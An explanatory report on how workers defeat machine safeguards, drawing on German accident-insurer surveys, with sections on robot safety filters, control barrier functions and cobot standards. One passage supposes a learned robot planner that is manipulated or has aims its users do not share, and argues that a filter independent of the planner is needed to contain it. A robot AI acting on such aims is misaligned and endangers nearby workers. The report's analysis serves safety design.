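# Defeated machine safety devices and the pressure to loosen robot safety filters

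## Safety devices, robot safety filters and the ways they are loosened

A machine safety device keeps people away from a machine's dangerous movements, or stops those movements when someone comes too close. Examples include the cover over a drive belt and the switch that halts a lathe when its door opens. People who run, install and build machines often switch such devices off or weaken them, usually because the devices slow the work. Researchers surveyed this practice in German factories in 2006 and again between 2020 and 2022.

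Robots now raise the same problem in software. Some run on models that learn their behaviour from data, and engineers can place a program called a safety filter between the model and the motors to change or block commands that would break a safety limit. A filter can be strict enough when delivered to contain a robot whose model has gone wrong. It is much less clear whether the filter would still be that strict after a year in a busy warehouse, and most of the evidence comes from older machines.

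### Guards, protective devices and the people around them

Most of the basic terms come from the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which governs machinery sold in the Union. A guard protects people with a physical barrier. A protective device is any other device that reduces the risk, alone or together with a guard. One example is a light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. The term "safeguard" covers both guards and protective devices.

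A fixed guard comes off only with tools. An interlocked guard opens by hand, but its interlock prevents the machine from starting dangerous movements until the guard is shut and gives a stop command whenever the guard opens. If a blade would keep turning long enough for someone to reach it, the regulation also requires a lock that holds the guard closed until the danger has passed, so the worker has to wait. For moving transmission parts, the regulation requires interlocked rather than fixed guards wherever people need frequent access, so the devices that impose the wait are where workers have to reach in most often.

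*Safety of machinery* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines defeating an interlock as bypassing it or making it inoperative, so that the machine runs in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protection. The definition covers defeat by hand or with readily available objects, in a way that a designer could reasonably foresee. This report uses the word more widely, for making any safeguard, including software, ineffective in breach of its rules of use, whether briefly or permanently. The standard also devotes a clause to designs that minimise the motivation to defeat, which makes the temptation partly the designer's responsibility and not only a failing of the worker. The incentive to defeat is the advantage that a person gains in a particular task by working without the safeguard.

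The manufacturer, the operator and the integrator can each loosen a safety device or filter. The manufacturer makes the machine, or has it made, and sells it under its own name; a firm that builds a machine for its own use also counts. The regulation uses "operator" more broadly than in ordinary speech, to include anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. The integrator, a role the regulation does not define, is the firm that builds a robot into a working installation and sets its safety limits. A bare robot arm is often what the regulation calls "partly completed machinery", an assembly that cannot perform a specific application until someone builds it into something else. An integrator that turns the arm into a welding cell will usually be a manufacturer in the legal sense, while a technician who later changes a limit in that cell is an operator.

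### The layers of a robot run by a learned model

Google DeepMind's robots are an example of how the layers fit together. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a system of two models. The orchestrator takes the user's request, breaks it into steps and checks whether each step has succeeded. The action model turns each step into movements. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then issues an instruction such as putting the rain jacket in the luggage. The action model splits that instruction into segments of a few seconds each, beginning with picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and turns each segment into gripper motions.

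In general terms, the orchestrator is a planner, the part of the software that decides what to do next, and the action model is a motion policy. Newer systems keep this division. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reported that the July 2026 generation can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a further version in November.

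A planner may misbehave because it makes an error, because someone manipulates it, or because training has left it with aims its users do not share. The safety filter sits between the motion policy and the motors and checks each command without needing to know the reason for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a learned policy that proposes actions and an independent mechanism that authorises them.

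A safety filter's independence from the planner is what matters most. Gemini Robotics 2 also has a function that stops the robot when a person comes too close, but the reasoning model itself detects the person and triggers the stop. This helps against ordinary accidents but much less against a planner that has gone wrong, because the faulty component has to trigger the stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the 1.5 generation, states that the equivalent feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and presents its safeguards as several imperfect layers. Even a separate filter may share a weakness with the planner. *Physical AI* cites work on voltage faults that can corrupt computations, and warns that otherwise isolated components may fail together through a common power supply.

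### The braking rule

The simplest useful filter limits a robot's speed according to its distance from the nearest person. A robot that moves at speed v and brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Suppose the person is d metres away and the robot must halt with at least m metres to spare. Then v²/(2a) can be no more than d − m, and solving for the speed gives

speed ≤ √(2a(d − m))

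If a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and a person is one metre away, a margin of 0.2 m allows it to move at up to 1.79 m/s. Raising the margin to 0.6 m lowers the limit by about 29%, to 1.26 m/s. At half a metre, the robot with the smaller margin may still move at about 1.1 m/s, but the one with the larger margin may not approach at all, so it cannot do a job half a metre from where someone stands all day.

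The rule has to act before anything has gone wrong, which is a large part of why people find it irritating. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that the basic difficulty in safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no limit now can lead to a state where disaster can no longer be prevented. For example, a robot moving at 3 m/s one metre from a person has not touched anyone, but it needs 2.25 m to stop.

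Someone can also loosen the filter by overstating the robot's braking deceleration. If they leave m at 0.6 m but raise the deceleration setting from 2 to 4 m/s², the permitted speed at one metre is again 1.79 m/s, the same as if they had cut the margin to 0.2 m. If the real brakes still manage only 2 m/s², the robot will stop 0.2 m from the person, despite the 0.6 m setting. An inspector who checked only the margin would miss the change.

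The rule also assumes that the robot reacts instantly, that its sensors are exact and that the person stands still. In industry, slowing or stopping a robot according to its measured distance from people is called speed and separation monitoring. Practical formulas for it add distance to allow for reaction time, sensor error and the person's movement, which makes them even stricter.

### Filters in general and the control barrier function

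*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) breaks a safety filter into a monitor, which checks whether a proposed command would keep the robot safe, a fallback policy that can always hold it in a safe state, and an intervention scheme that overrides the command when the check fails. For the braking rule, the fallback is to brake. The filter guarantees safety only if the robot starts in a state from which the fallback works. *Physical AI* adds that a filter needs fresh estimates of the robot's state, justified bounds on their uncertainty and something to fall back on when its own calculation fails.

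*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, describes two main styles of intervention. Some filters switch to a backup controller, while others gradually adjust the command to find a safe one close to the original. Switching interferes least in principle, but *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* notes that it can cause chatter and erratic motion when the controller keeps pushing the robot towards the limit. People who work next to a robot that moves this way have a reason to want the filter changed.

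Many filters of the gradual kind rest on a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. It comes down to one condition on every command:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbol x stands for the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds, and u for the command. The function h(x) measures how far the robot is from breaking its limit. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The dotted ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes if the motors carry out u. The function α equals zero at zero and grows with h, and it sets how fast h may fall. Far from the limit, the robot may approach it quickly. At the limit, the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further. From all the commands that satisfy the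 condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the planner's command.

For the braking robot, a natural choice is h = d − m − v²/(2a), the room left over if the robot started braking now. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that monitors a quantity of this kind, the stopping margin, and blends in braking when it falls below a threshold. If the robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person one metre away, with a = 2 m/s² and m = 0.2 m, then h is 0.55 m and the braking rule is satisfied. If α(h) = γh for a constant γ, then with γ at 1 per second the condition forces the robot to start slowing at once, by at least 0.9 m/s². With γ at 4 per second, the robot could go on accelerating at up to 2.4 m/s². Both filters treat the same states as safe, but the one with the smaller γ steps in earlier.

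The filter can therefore be loosened in two ways. Lowering m changes what counts as safe. Raising γ keeps the same definition but lets the robot get closer to the boundary before the filter acts, which is harmless if the model of the robot is perfect but otherwise leaves less room for error. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) designed an industrial filter in which a single parameter sets how aggressively it intervenes. The safety guarantee holds under their assumptions about disturbances, and they list a transparent tuning interface among industry's requirements for such filters. This is convenient, but it also means that a filter's behaviour near people may depend on one number.

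### Four routes of loosening

Loosening is any change, authorized or not, that makes a safety limit less strict. It happens in four ways.

The most familiar way to loosen a safeguard is for the user to defeat it. Someone on site breaks the rules by disabling the safeguard or interfering with the signals it depends on.

Permitted reconfiguration loosens a safety filter without breaking any rule. A robot's maker may leave the margin adjustable between 0.2 m and 0.6 m, and an integrator with a cramped cell and a production target may choose 0.2 m. The Machinery Regulation also provides for machines that must sometimes run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled, but it sets conditions. The mode selector must shut off all other modes, allow dangerous movements only while someone keeps hold of a control and only at reduced risk, and prevent anyone from triggering those movements through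 the machine's sensors. If a machine cannot meet all these conditions together, other protective measures must make the work safe. A software margin can be reset without any such safeguards unless the maker has built some in.

The maker can change a setting or default without anyone on site. One software update can lower the safety margin on every robot of a model overnight, including those whose owners were content with the old margin. The regulation requires machines to keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. The log must be available for five years, but only to authorities that make a reasoned request.

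It is harder to hold anyone responsible for slow drift. For example, a team lowers the margin from 0.6 m to 0.5 m for an urgent order, nobody gets hurt, and 0.5 m becomes the starting point for the next exception. Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety rule as normal, and it can happen through any of the other routes. If the rules allow a special mode for an hour's maintenance and people then leave it on for months, reconfiguration has become drift.

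The remedy depends on how the filter is loosened. A tamper-proof lock on the settings may stop a user but not an update from the manufacturer. The regulation addresses part of this gap by requiring manufacturers to establish the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and to design control systems so that neither operators nor the machine itself can modify settings where this could lead to hazardous situations. The word "could" is open to dispute, because an integrator who cuts a margin from 0.6 m to 0.5 m will say that the change could not lead to a hazardous situation.

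### A daily cost without a visible daily benefit

If sensors were exact, a well-made safety filter would intervene almost only when a command was dangerous, and people would have little reason to loosen it. Real filters have to allow for uncertainty by tightening the limit, so they also block harmless motions. The extent to which a filter does this is its conservatism, and a stop or slowdown that it triggers when there was no danger is a nuisance stop. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) gives the filter only the task of keeping the system safe, and does not require it to do the job well. This makes the filter easier to design than a controller that must also perform, but it also means the filter is not designed to maintain the output by which everyone around it is judged.

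Safety filters can make robots worse at their tasks as well as slower. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which deals with the learned motion policies that robots like DeepMind's use, points out that a filter's corrections can push a policy away from the behaviour in its training demonstrations. The robot may then fumble the task, and the people watching will blame the filter. Researchers have begun to measure this loss of performance, which varies a good deal with the filter and the task.

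By contrast, hardly anyone sees the filter's benefit. If, for illustration, a planner issued a truly dangerous command once in 10,000 working hours, someone who worked beside the robot for 2,000 hours a year would wait five years, on average, for the filter to prevent one injury, but would experience its slowdowns every day. They might well not notice when it did prevent one, because from a few steps away a robot that halts to keep its planner from swinging an arm into someone looks the same as one that halts because of a shadow.

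A worker who opens a guard on a machine tool can see the blade, but a planner's fault is invisible until the planner acts. Better planners make this problem worse, because the filter has fewer errors to catch but slows the robot just as much, so each month without a dangerous command looks like evidence that the limit was too strict. That evidence is weak, because a planner that issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours will get through a 170-hour month without one more than 98% of the time, whatever the safety margin.

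## Machine guards in factories: the German surveys of 2006 and 2020–2022

Accident records show little about how often people defeat safeguards. Germany's statutory accident insurers, which compensate injured workers and inspect workplaces, counted about 677,000 machine accidents between 1996 and 2000. In 62,080 of them the operator reached into the machine or came too close while running it, but the statistics had no code for a defeated safeguard. In September 2003 the insurers' federation, the HVBG, began a two-year project to find out by asking people. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with safeguards on machines"). The insurers' institute for occupational safety, IFA, later described this as the only systematic study of the subject and ran a shorter survey that ended in 2022.

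### What the 37% counts

The best-known figure from the 2006 study is 37%, but sources disagree about whether it refers to machines or protective devices. A press release from the time, on the website of DGUV (the German Social Accident Insurance, which succeeded the HVBG), gives it as at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German commission on safety standards, applies it to protective devices.

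The questionnaire asked respondents what percentage of the *safeguards* on machines they believed to be permanently defeated, and what percentage temporarily. The annex, which DGUV also publishes, gives average answers of 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. The 37% is therefore a share of safeguards, and the press release is wrong on this point.

This number is based on opinions the project team collected in 2004, not on inspections of a random sample of machines. The team had considered a full count but rejected it because the metal industry's insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. It surveyed 940 people, mostly from metalworking firms or the inspectorates that supervised them. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were people from firms attending the insurers' courses. Their answers varied widely. For permanent defeat, the standard deviation of the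 estimates was 14.5 percentage points, larger than the average. Inspectors' estimates added up to 38% and company safety specialists' to 32%. The specialists' total may have been lower because they knew their plants better or because they judged their own work kindly.

The same people estimated that defeated safeguards caused about 25% of machine accidents, again with a standard deviation as large as the average. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) still relied on experts' judgement that a good quarter of machine accidents stem from defeat. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reported about 10,000 injuries a year in *GERMANY* (2022) and credited IFA's newer survey, although the published results of that survey contain no injury count. The 10,000 is probably the old 25% estimate multiplied by the annual number of machine accidents, in which case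 it is also based on opinion.

### 202 machines that people had already defeated

For the other half of the 2006 study, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or someone at the firm pointed one out. They documented 202 machines, 71% of them in firms with fewer than 250 employees. Because the sample included only machines with defeated safeguards, it can be used to describe defeat but not to estimate how common it is.

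A quarter of the machines were machining centres, which mill and drill under computer control and change their own tools. Lathes with computer numerical control (CNC) made up 16%, presses 13% and CNC milling machines 7%. Of the 279 defeated safeguards recorded, 148 were position switches or locks on movable guards, 101 were fixed guards and only five were light barriers or light curtains. People may leave light curtains alone because they do not get in the way, or the firms may have had few of them, since machines of this kind mostly have doors. The inspectors did not record how many safeguards of each type the firms had. Only 4 of the 126 methods the inspectors described involved a change to software. Such changes may have been rare, or the inspectors may have missed them, because an altered program is harder to notice than a missing cover.

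In about three quarters of cases, people defeated the safeguard without buying or making anything. The average time was 12 minutes in the 97 cases where inspectors learned how long it had taken. People could quickly reverse about 90% of the changes, but in 69% of cases they left the safeguard defeated when the machine went back to automatic production, so a change made for one task became the machine's normal condition.

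Of the machines with a known year of construction, 58% were built in 1995 or later. The CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European Union requirements, appeared on 109 machines. That is 54% of all 202 machines and 72% of the 151 whose markings the inspectors recorded. Apfeld and colleagues put the share at about half in one chapter and at 75% in another, and both figures seem to come from the same table.

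Neither percentage shows that people defeat safeguards more often on CE-marked machines than on others, because nobody counted the CE-marked machines whose safeguards were intact. The 2006 team still suspected a connection, because cases became more frequent among machines built from 1995 onwards, when the EU's machinery directive became binding. The team thought that manufacturers unsure how to comply had simply enclosed their machines. That is plausible, but factories in 2004 probably also had more machines from the late 1990s than from the 1970s, which could explain some of the increase.

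### Work that the safeguard ruled out

The inspectors noted the tasks for which people had defeated each machine's safeguards, often several per machine. The most common were setting up (101 times), ordinary automatic production (100), program testing (55) and fine adjustment (47). The 940 respondents to the short questionnaire could tick three occasions, and most often chose clearing faults on the machine (45%) and setting up (40%).

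Manufacturers often left workers no safe way to do the work. Of the 100 machines with safeguards defeated for automatic production, 60 had no safe provision for the manual work that came up during it. Of the 82 with safeguards defeated for special tasks such as setting up, 63 had no safe provision for those tasks. These counts are rough, since another chapter of the same study gives the share without a safe solution as only 30 to 40%.

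A machine that complies with its standard can still give operators a reason to defeat its safeguards, as one machining centre from 2001 did. The firm used it to finish large, one-off moulds, reducing errors of up to 0.05 mm to 0.01 mm. Before cutting, the operator had to steer the tool by hand to a starting point inside a recess of the mould, but could not see that point well enough through the window of the closed door. The machine had a setup mode for such work, but it limited the spindle to 50 revolutions per minute, and the high-speed cutter needed at least 5,000 to avoid being destroyed on contact with the metal. The operators therefore kept the door interlock permanently defeated, which allowed every movement at full speed with the door open.

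Apfeld and colleagues considered possible solutions. A touch probe might not have been accurate enough, and it would have needed a new program for each mould, which was uneconomic for single pieces that took about five hours each. A camera would get dirty and show no depth. They suggested a further operating mode, already provided for in the standard for machining centres, that would let the operator move the machine with the door open but with restricted functions. The door could close once the operator had set the starting point.

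Missing modes do not explain every case, since 40 of the 100 machines with safeguards defeated for automatic production had safe provision for manual work. Among these 40, 7 of 12 CNC lathes and milling machines had a safeguard that slowed the work, and 5 of 8 machining centres had one that blocked the view. The researchers doubted the complaint about the view, because coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece whether or not the door is open. They also warned that people often misused the modes manufacturers had provided for watching the process with reduced protection.

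### Reasons for defeat and judgements of danger

The 940 respondents gave 1,605 reasons for defeating safety devices, and 43% of these concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. Another 15% concerned convenience, and about 11% concerned ignorance or underestimation of the danger. A better view of the work came up more often in the answers about the 202 machines, where around a quarter cited it as the benefit. About as many cited a faster process or higher productivity, and 9% said that the job could not be done otherwise.

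In 68 cases, the questionnaire recorded an estimate of how much longer it would take to clear a fault with the safeguard working. These estimates averaged 59%, though a few of several hundred percent raised the average. Pay depended on output for about 28% of the operators.

In 83% of cases the operator reportedly believed that defeating the safeguard benefited the firm. Firms tolerated the practice in about 60% of cases and expected it in 14%. On 19 machines the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the firm how to do it, and 10 machines had arrived with the necessary key, code or tool. A worker who defeats a safeguard may therefore be doing what both the employer and the supplier seem to want.

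On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from defeating machine guards at 4.23 on average, and operators rated it at 2.53. Only 7% of operators felt unsafe. The psychologists on the team attributed the operators' lower sense of danger to experience, because each shift without an accident reinforces the shortcut, until "nothing has happened a thousand times" turns into "nothing ever happens". Someone who judges a robot's filter too strict because its planner has behaved well for a month is reasoning in a similar way.

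Some of the "operators' ratings" were inspectors' guesses, because the form told inspectors to fill in the operator's view themselves if they could not reach the operator. Operators took part in only about half of the forms. The average rating did not differ significantly between forms completed with and without help from the firm's staff, so the gap may be real, but its size is uncertain. Inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near accidents on the 202 machines, though the researchers cautioned that defeat had not necessarily caused all of them.

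### The survey of 2020–2022

IFA's later survey had 16 questions and took less than five minutes. IFA distributed it at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and through social media advertising, and 839 people answered. The results appeared in 2024 as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Nearly 70% of the respondents were safety professionals, and 56% worked in or for firms with at least 250 employees.

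These respondents estimated that 27.2% of the machines in their firms ran with a defeated safeguard, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. The estimate was 39.6% in wood and metal firms, compared with 22.4% in chemicals and 23.6% in the sector that covers energy, textiles, electrical goods and media. The other sectors each had fewer than 100 respondents, too few for separate figures.

The pattern of defeat matched that of 2006. Among respondents, 45.4% thought that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, 32.1% thought the same of fixed guards, and 14.9% of protective devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. The main occasions respondents named were troubleshooting and fault clearance (63.3%), setup and adjustment (52.1%), and repair (51.1%). All three usually require someone to watch a moving part closely or move it precisely. DGUV concluded that operators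 have an incentive to defeat the safeguard wherever the manufacturer provides no adequate safe mode for such work.

Of the respondents, 50.7% knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated, and only 16.9% answered with a clear no. Manufacturers' own employees had defeated safeguards during installation or servicing, according to 21.3% of respondents. Some added that fitters had given instructions for doing so, or that the machine had come with substitute parts for the purpose. The 2006 inspectors had found the same behaviour on a smaller scale, which suggests that customers still learn the practice partly from the firms that are supposed to prevent it.

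### Firms that tolerate defeat

DGUV compared firms whose managers tolerated the defeat of safeguards, at least under certain circumstances, with firms whose managers did not. In the tolerant firms, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% in the others. The estimated shares of machines with permanently defeated safeguards were 10.9% and 5.7%. The "accident rate" was 36.8% in the tolerant firms and 17.9% in the others. DGUV took this as a sign that managers have a huge influence on safety.

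Toleration by superiors may well have a large influence on whether workers defeat safeguards, but the survey cannot measure it. Toleration was measured by asking whether a superior had known of a case. The answer can only be yes where somebody had defeated a safeguard, so part of the link between toleration and defeat is built into the question. Company size is another possible explanation for the link. Respondents in firms with fewer than 50 employees estimated that 37.1% of machines were affected, against 23.1% in large firms, and they were also more likely to report that a manager had known.

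The accident rate appears to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident, at any time, caused by a defeated safety device in a firm where they worked or which they supervised. It does not measure how often people were injured. A consultant who remembers one crushed finger in twenty years would count toward it, while a newcomer who has heard of none would not. Well-informed respondents are also more likely to know both about accidents and about what managers overlooked, which alone could produce a correlation between the two.

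In the published results, DGUV writes that the 18.6% of respondents who found defeat acceptable, or tolerable in exceptional cases, all came from firms with fewer than 50 employees. This cannot be right as stated, because such firms supplied only 14% of the respondents.

Two thirds of respondents (66.9%) chose a clear commitment by managers against defeating safeguards as a remedy. Only "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery, were chosen more often (72.4%).

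### Whether defeat has declined

Set side by side, the two surveys seem to show a fall of almost ten percentage points.

| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Where the researchers found them | Insurers' courses and inspectorates | Fairs, seminars, journals, social media |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| What the percentage counts | Safeguards | Machines |
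| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

The change of unit from safeguards to machines matters because a machine counts as soon as one of its safeguards is defeated. For example, if a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and someone has defeated one safeguard on each of four machines, 40% of the machines are affected but only 10% of the safeguards. If respondents took both questions literally, the fall from 37% of safeguards to 27% of machines would understate the decline.

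It is doubtful that the earlier respondents distinguished safeguards from machines. The HVBG's own press release reported the figure for safeguards as a figure for machines, and respondents who were guessing may have confused the two as well. If they did, the fairest comparison is with wood and metal firms in the newer survey, because the earlier respondents came mainly from metalworking. The newer estimate for those firms is 39.6%, slightly above the old 37%. The surveys are therefore consistent with either a large decline or none, depending on how the earlier respondents read the question.

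Some separate evidence suggests improvement. When IFA asked about the previous ten years, 57.3% of respondents thought defeat had become less common, 18.5% thought it had become more common and 24.2% saw no change. However, they were mostly safety professionals judging a decade of work in their own field, and they had volunteered to answer a questionnaire on this subject. Inspectors could settle the matter by checking a random sample of machines at intervals, but neither German survey did this.

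### Evidence from Switzerland and Britain

Evidence from other countries is more limited. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a Canadian paper, reports that the Swiss accident insurer Suva surveyed 300 companies and found defeated protective devices in half of them. A company with one affected machine among a hundred counts the same as one where every machine is affected, so the figure does not show that Swiss workshops are worse than German ones.

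Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), commissioned a small study of why operators of CNC machines defeat interlocks. According to the summary of *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeat as "the norm". It happened most often during setting, testing a program, clearing metal chips and removing rough edges. HSE warned that the findings might not hold for British engineering as a whole, but the list of tasks is close to the German one, even though it came from people in a different country with different inspectors.

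The British researchers sorted the influences on operators into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing ones, terms common in health psychology. Predisposing influences are what people believe beforehand, enabling influences make an action possible, and reinforcing influences reward or punish it afterwards. The German findings fit this scheme well. Operators thought the danger was slight and needed about 12 minutes to defeat a device. Afterwards they worked faster, and their bosses did not object. A safety talk addresses only the belief, which may be why many more of IFA's respondents chose better safeguards or management commitment as a remedy than chose more regular instruction (44%).

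### The incentive matrix

If people defeat safeguards mainly because they gain something by it, a designer can look for that gain before anyone builds the machine. IFA developed a matrix for this, and the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, ISO's standard on interlocks, included it in an annex as guidance for designers. The designer lists the tasks over the machine's life, such as setting up, production, fault-finding and cleaning. For each task, the designer notes which operating modes allow it, whether a worker can do it in those modes with the safeguard working, and what the worker would gain without the safeguard, such as a better view, more speed, fewer interruptions or greater freedom of movement. The design needs to change if a task is impossible with the safeguard working or much easier without it.

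An imaginary CNC lathe has started to leave ripples on the parts it turns, and the operator wants to watch the tool meet the metal to find out why. In one version of the lathe, the spindle turns only while the door is shut, and spray covers the window. The other version adds a safe setup mode, in which the spindle turns with the door open, but only at reduced speed and only while the operator holds down a switch. The entries below are illustrative judgements of the kind a designer would make.

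| Fault-finding on a lathe | Without a safe setup mode | With a safe setup mode |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator do it with the interlock working? | No, except by guessing between stops | Yes |
| Better view if defeated | Large advantage | None |
| Faster work if defeated | Large advantage | Small advantage |
| Fewer interruptions if defeated | Large advantage | Small advantage |
| Greater freedom of movement if defeated | Some advantage | Small advantage |
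| Incentive to defeat | High | Low |

As a rough illustration, suppose that finding a fault takes ten looks at the tool, and that without the setup mode each look takes an extra 40 seconds to stop the spindle, open and close the door, and restart. Defeating the interlock then saves 400 seconds per fault, so an operator who spends the 2006 average of about 12 minutes defeating it recovers that time during the second fault. If the setup mode cuts the extra time to 5 seconds a look, defeating the interlock saves only 50 seconds per fault, and the operator recovers the 12 minutes during the fifteenth. At one fault a week, that takes more than three months.

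However, the setup mode has to suit the work. If the ripples appear only at 1,500 revolutions per minute and the mode allows 50, the operator cannot reproduce the fault, and the entries in the left-hand column reappear in the right-hand one. The 2006 study describes operators of CNC lathes who did jobs such as polishing with emery in automatic mode, with the safeguard defeated, because the spindle speeds in setup mode were too low. A designer who ticks "setup mode available" without trying the task would miss the incentive to defeat the safeguard.

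The matrix also leaves out much of what the surveys found, such as output-linked pay, superiors who ignore bypassing and fitters who show how it is done. Researchers in Quebec tried to cover these factors with a broader tool for machines already in use. They collected 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards from the literature and grouped them under ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour and company climate. The tool estimates how likely workers are to bypass a safeguard during each activity.

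In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*, five safety practitioners applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities in four plants. They reported 82% satisfaction overall, and the researchers redefined some of the incentives in response to their comments. The practitioners could also use the estimates to decide which machines to improve first. But a member of the research team had guided them, and they had picked machines whose safeguards workers were already bypassing. The test could therefore show that practitioners found the tool usable, but not that it can predict which safeguards people will defeat.

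## Collaborative robots: how factories configure and guard them

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot arm sold for work beside people without a fence. A lathe is guarded by a door and a switch, but a cobot relies on settings for how fast it may move, how hard it may push and how quickly it must stop. Someone enters these settings when the robot goes into service, and they can be changed later. Loosening them takes no tools and leaves no missing cover for an inspector to notice. This makes cobots a closer precedent for a robot safety filter than the machine tools in the German surveys.

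### What cobots do in practice

Interviews suggest that workers and cobots rarely handle the same part. Nine manufacturing experts interviewed for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) described most cobot applications as low-level interaction, such as a worker pressing a start or stop button. Companies interviewed for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) reported more collaborative applications and fewer cages, though jobs such as welding stayed behind cages. One interviewee saw few truly collaborative applications and thought robots were valuable mainly because they can work without waiting for a human. *Success factors for introducing industrial human-robot interaction in practice* (Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, 2020) also found only a few applications in practice, despite comparatively low costs.

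Workers and cobots may cooperate little even when they share a task. In *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot* (2016), assembly workers put screws in place and the cobot tightened them. The paper also cites an earlier questionnaire in which workers' experience of fenceless robots was rather negative at first and improved with time, but never became as positive as their experience of fenced ones. Demand for fenceless robots may therefore come more from factory planners than from workers.

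The largest recent survey is *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), by the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA. It surveyed 203 experts across Europe in the winter of 2024, 55% of whom worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. The institute reports that 71% were already deploying stationary cobots, based on 165 answers. The 71% combines the answers "every project", "multiple projects" and "pilot testing or limited number of projects". The question asked how likely their facility was to invest in fenceless robotics within two years, so some respondents may have been describing plans. The percentage also gives a plant with one trial robot the same weight as a plant with fifty.

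Fenceless cobots can have safeguards beyond the robot's own limits. More than 40% of the participants reported using laser scanners, light curtains and limits on the robot's axes and working space, while fewer than 5% mentioned touch-sensitive robot skin or ultrasonic sensors. It is therefore unclear what share of cobots work beside people with only their own limits as a safeguard, and field data on their speeds are even scarcer.

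Many firms also seem unsure of the rules. In *Experiences and expectations of collaborative robots in industry and academia*, Aaltonen and Salmi (2019) surveyed robot makers and distributors, integrators, users and academics online, and used the answers to describe the needs of Finnish industry. In every group, the main barrier to adopting cobots was a lack of knowledge, including knowledge of safety legislation. Such a firm could set its limits far too tight or far too loose and have trouble recognising the error.

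### Only an application can be collaborative

A new edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself. Part 2, available in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots that an integrator has built into a working installation. Both parts state that only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative, and neither uses the term "collaborative robot". In Part 2, the application includes the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment as well as the arm.

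Part 2 notes that the same kind of application can carry different risks, and gives the example of a robot handling a small hot metal bolt or a large box of paper tissues. An arm shown to be safe beside people while it moves tissues may not be safe with bolts. A new gripper, a new part or a faster program therefore creates a different application, which the old validation does not fully cover.

A conventional cobot repeats a program that the integrator can inspect to see where the arm will pass and which part of a worker's body it might hit. A robot run by a learned planner composes its own movements from a spoken request, so it has no fixed task program to validate, and the integrator has to choose limits that hold for anything the planner might attempt. Those limits will usually be stricter and will irritate people more.

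Part 1 of the standard, which covers the robot itself, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* in Machine Design. The article is from Teradyne, which owns the cobot maker Universal Robots. Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety-related controls. Mitsubishi Electric, another robot maker, puts the limits for the lighter class at a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 mm/s. Robots that exceed any of these limits can still work beside people, but their safety functions must meet the higher class's requirements.

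The standard is voluntary. Part 2 is one way to meet the EU's 2006 machinery directive, the predecessor of the 2023 regulation, but it gives a presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

### How an integrator sets the limits

The integrator starts with a risk assessment, working out for each task who might be near the robot, what the arm could hit and whether it could trap someone against a fixed object. The integrator then decides how to protect people. Part 2 has separate clauses for hand-guided robots, for speed and separation monitoring, and for power and force limiting, in which the robot may touch people, but only gently.

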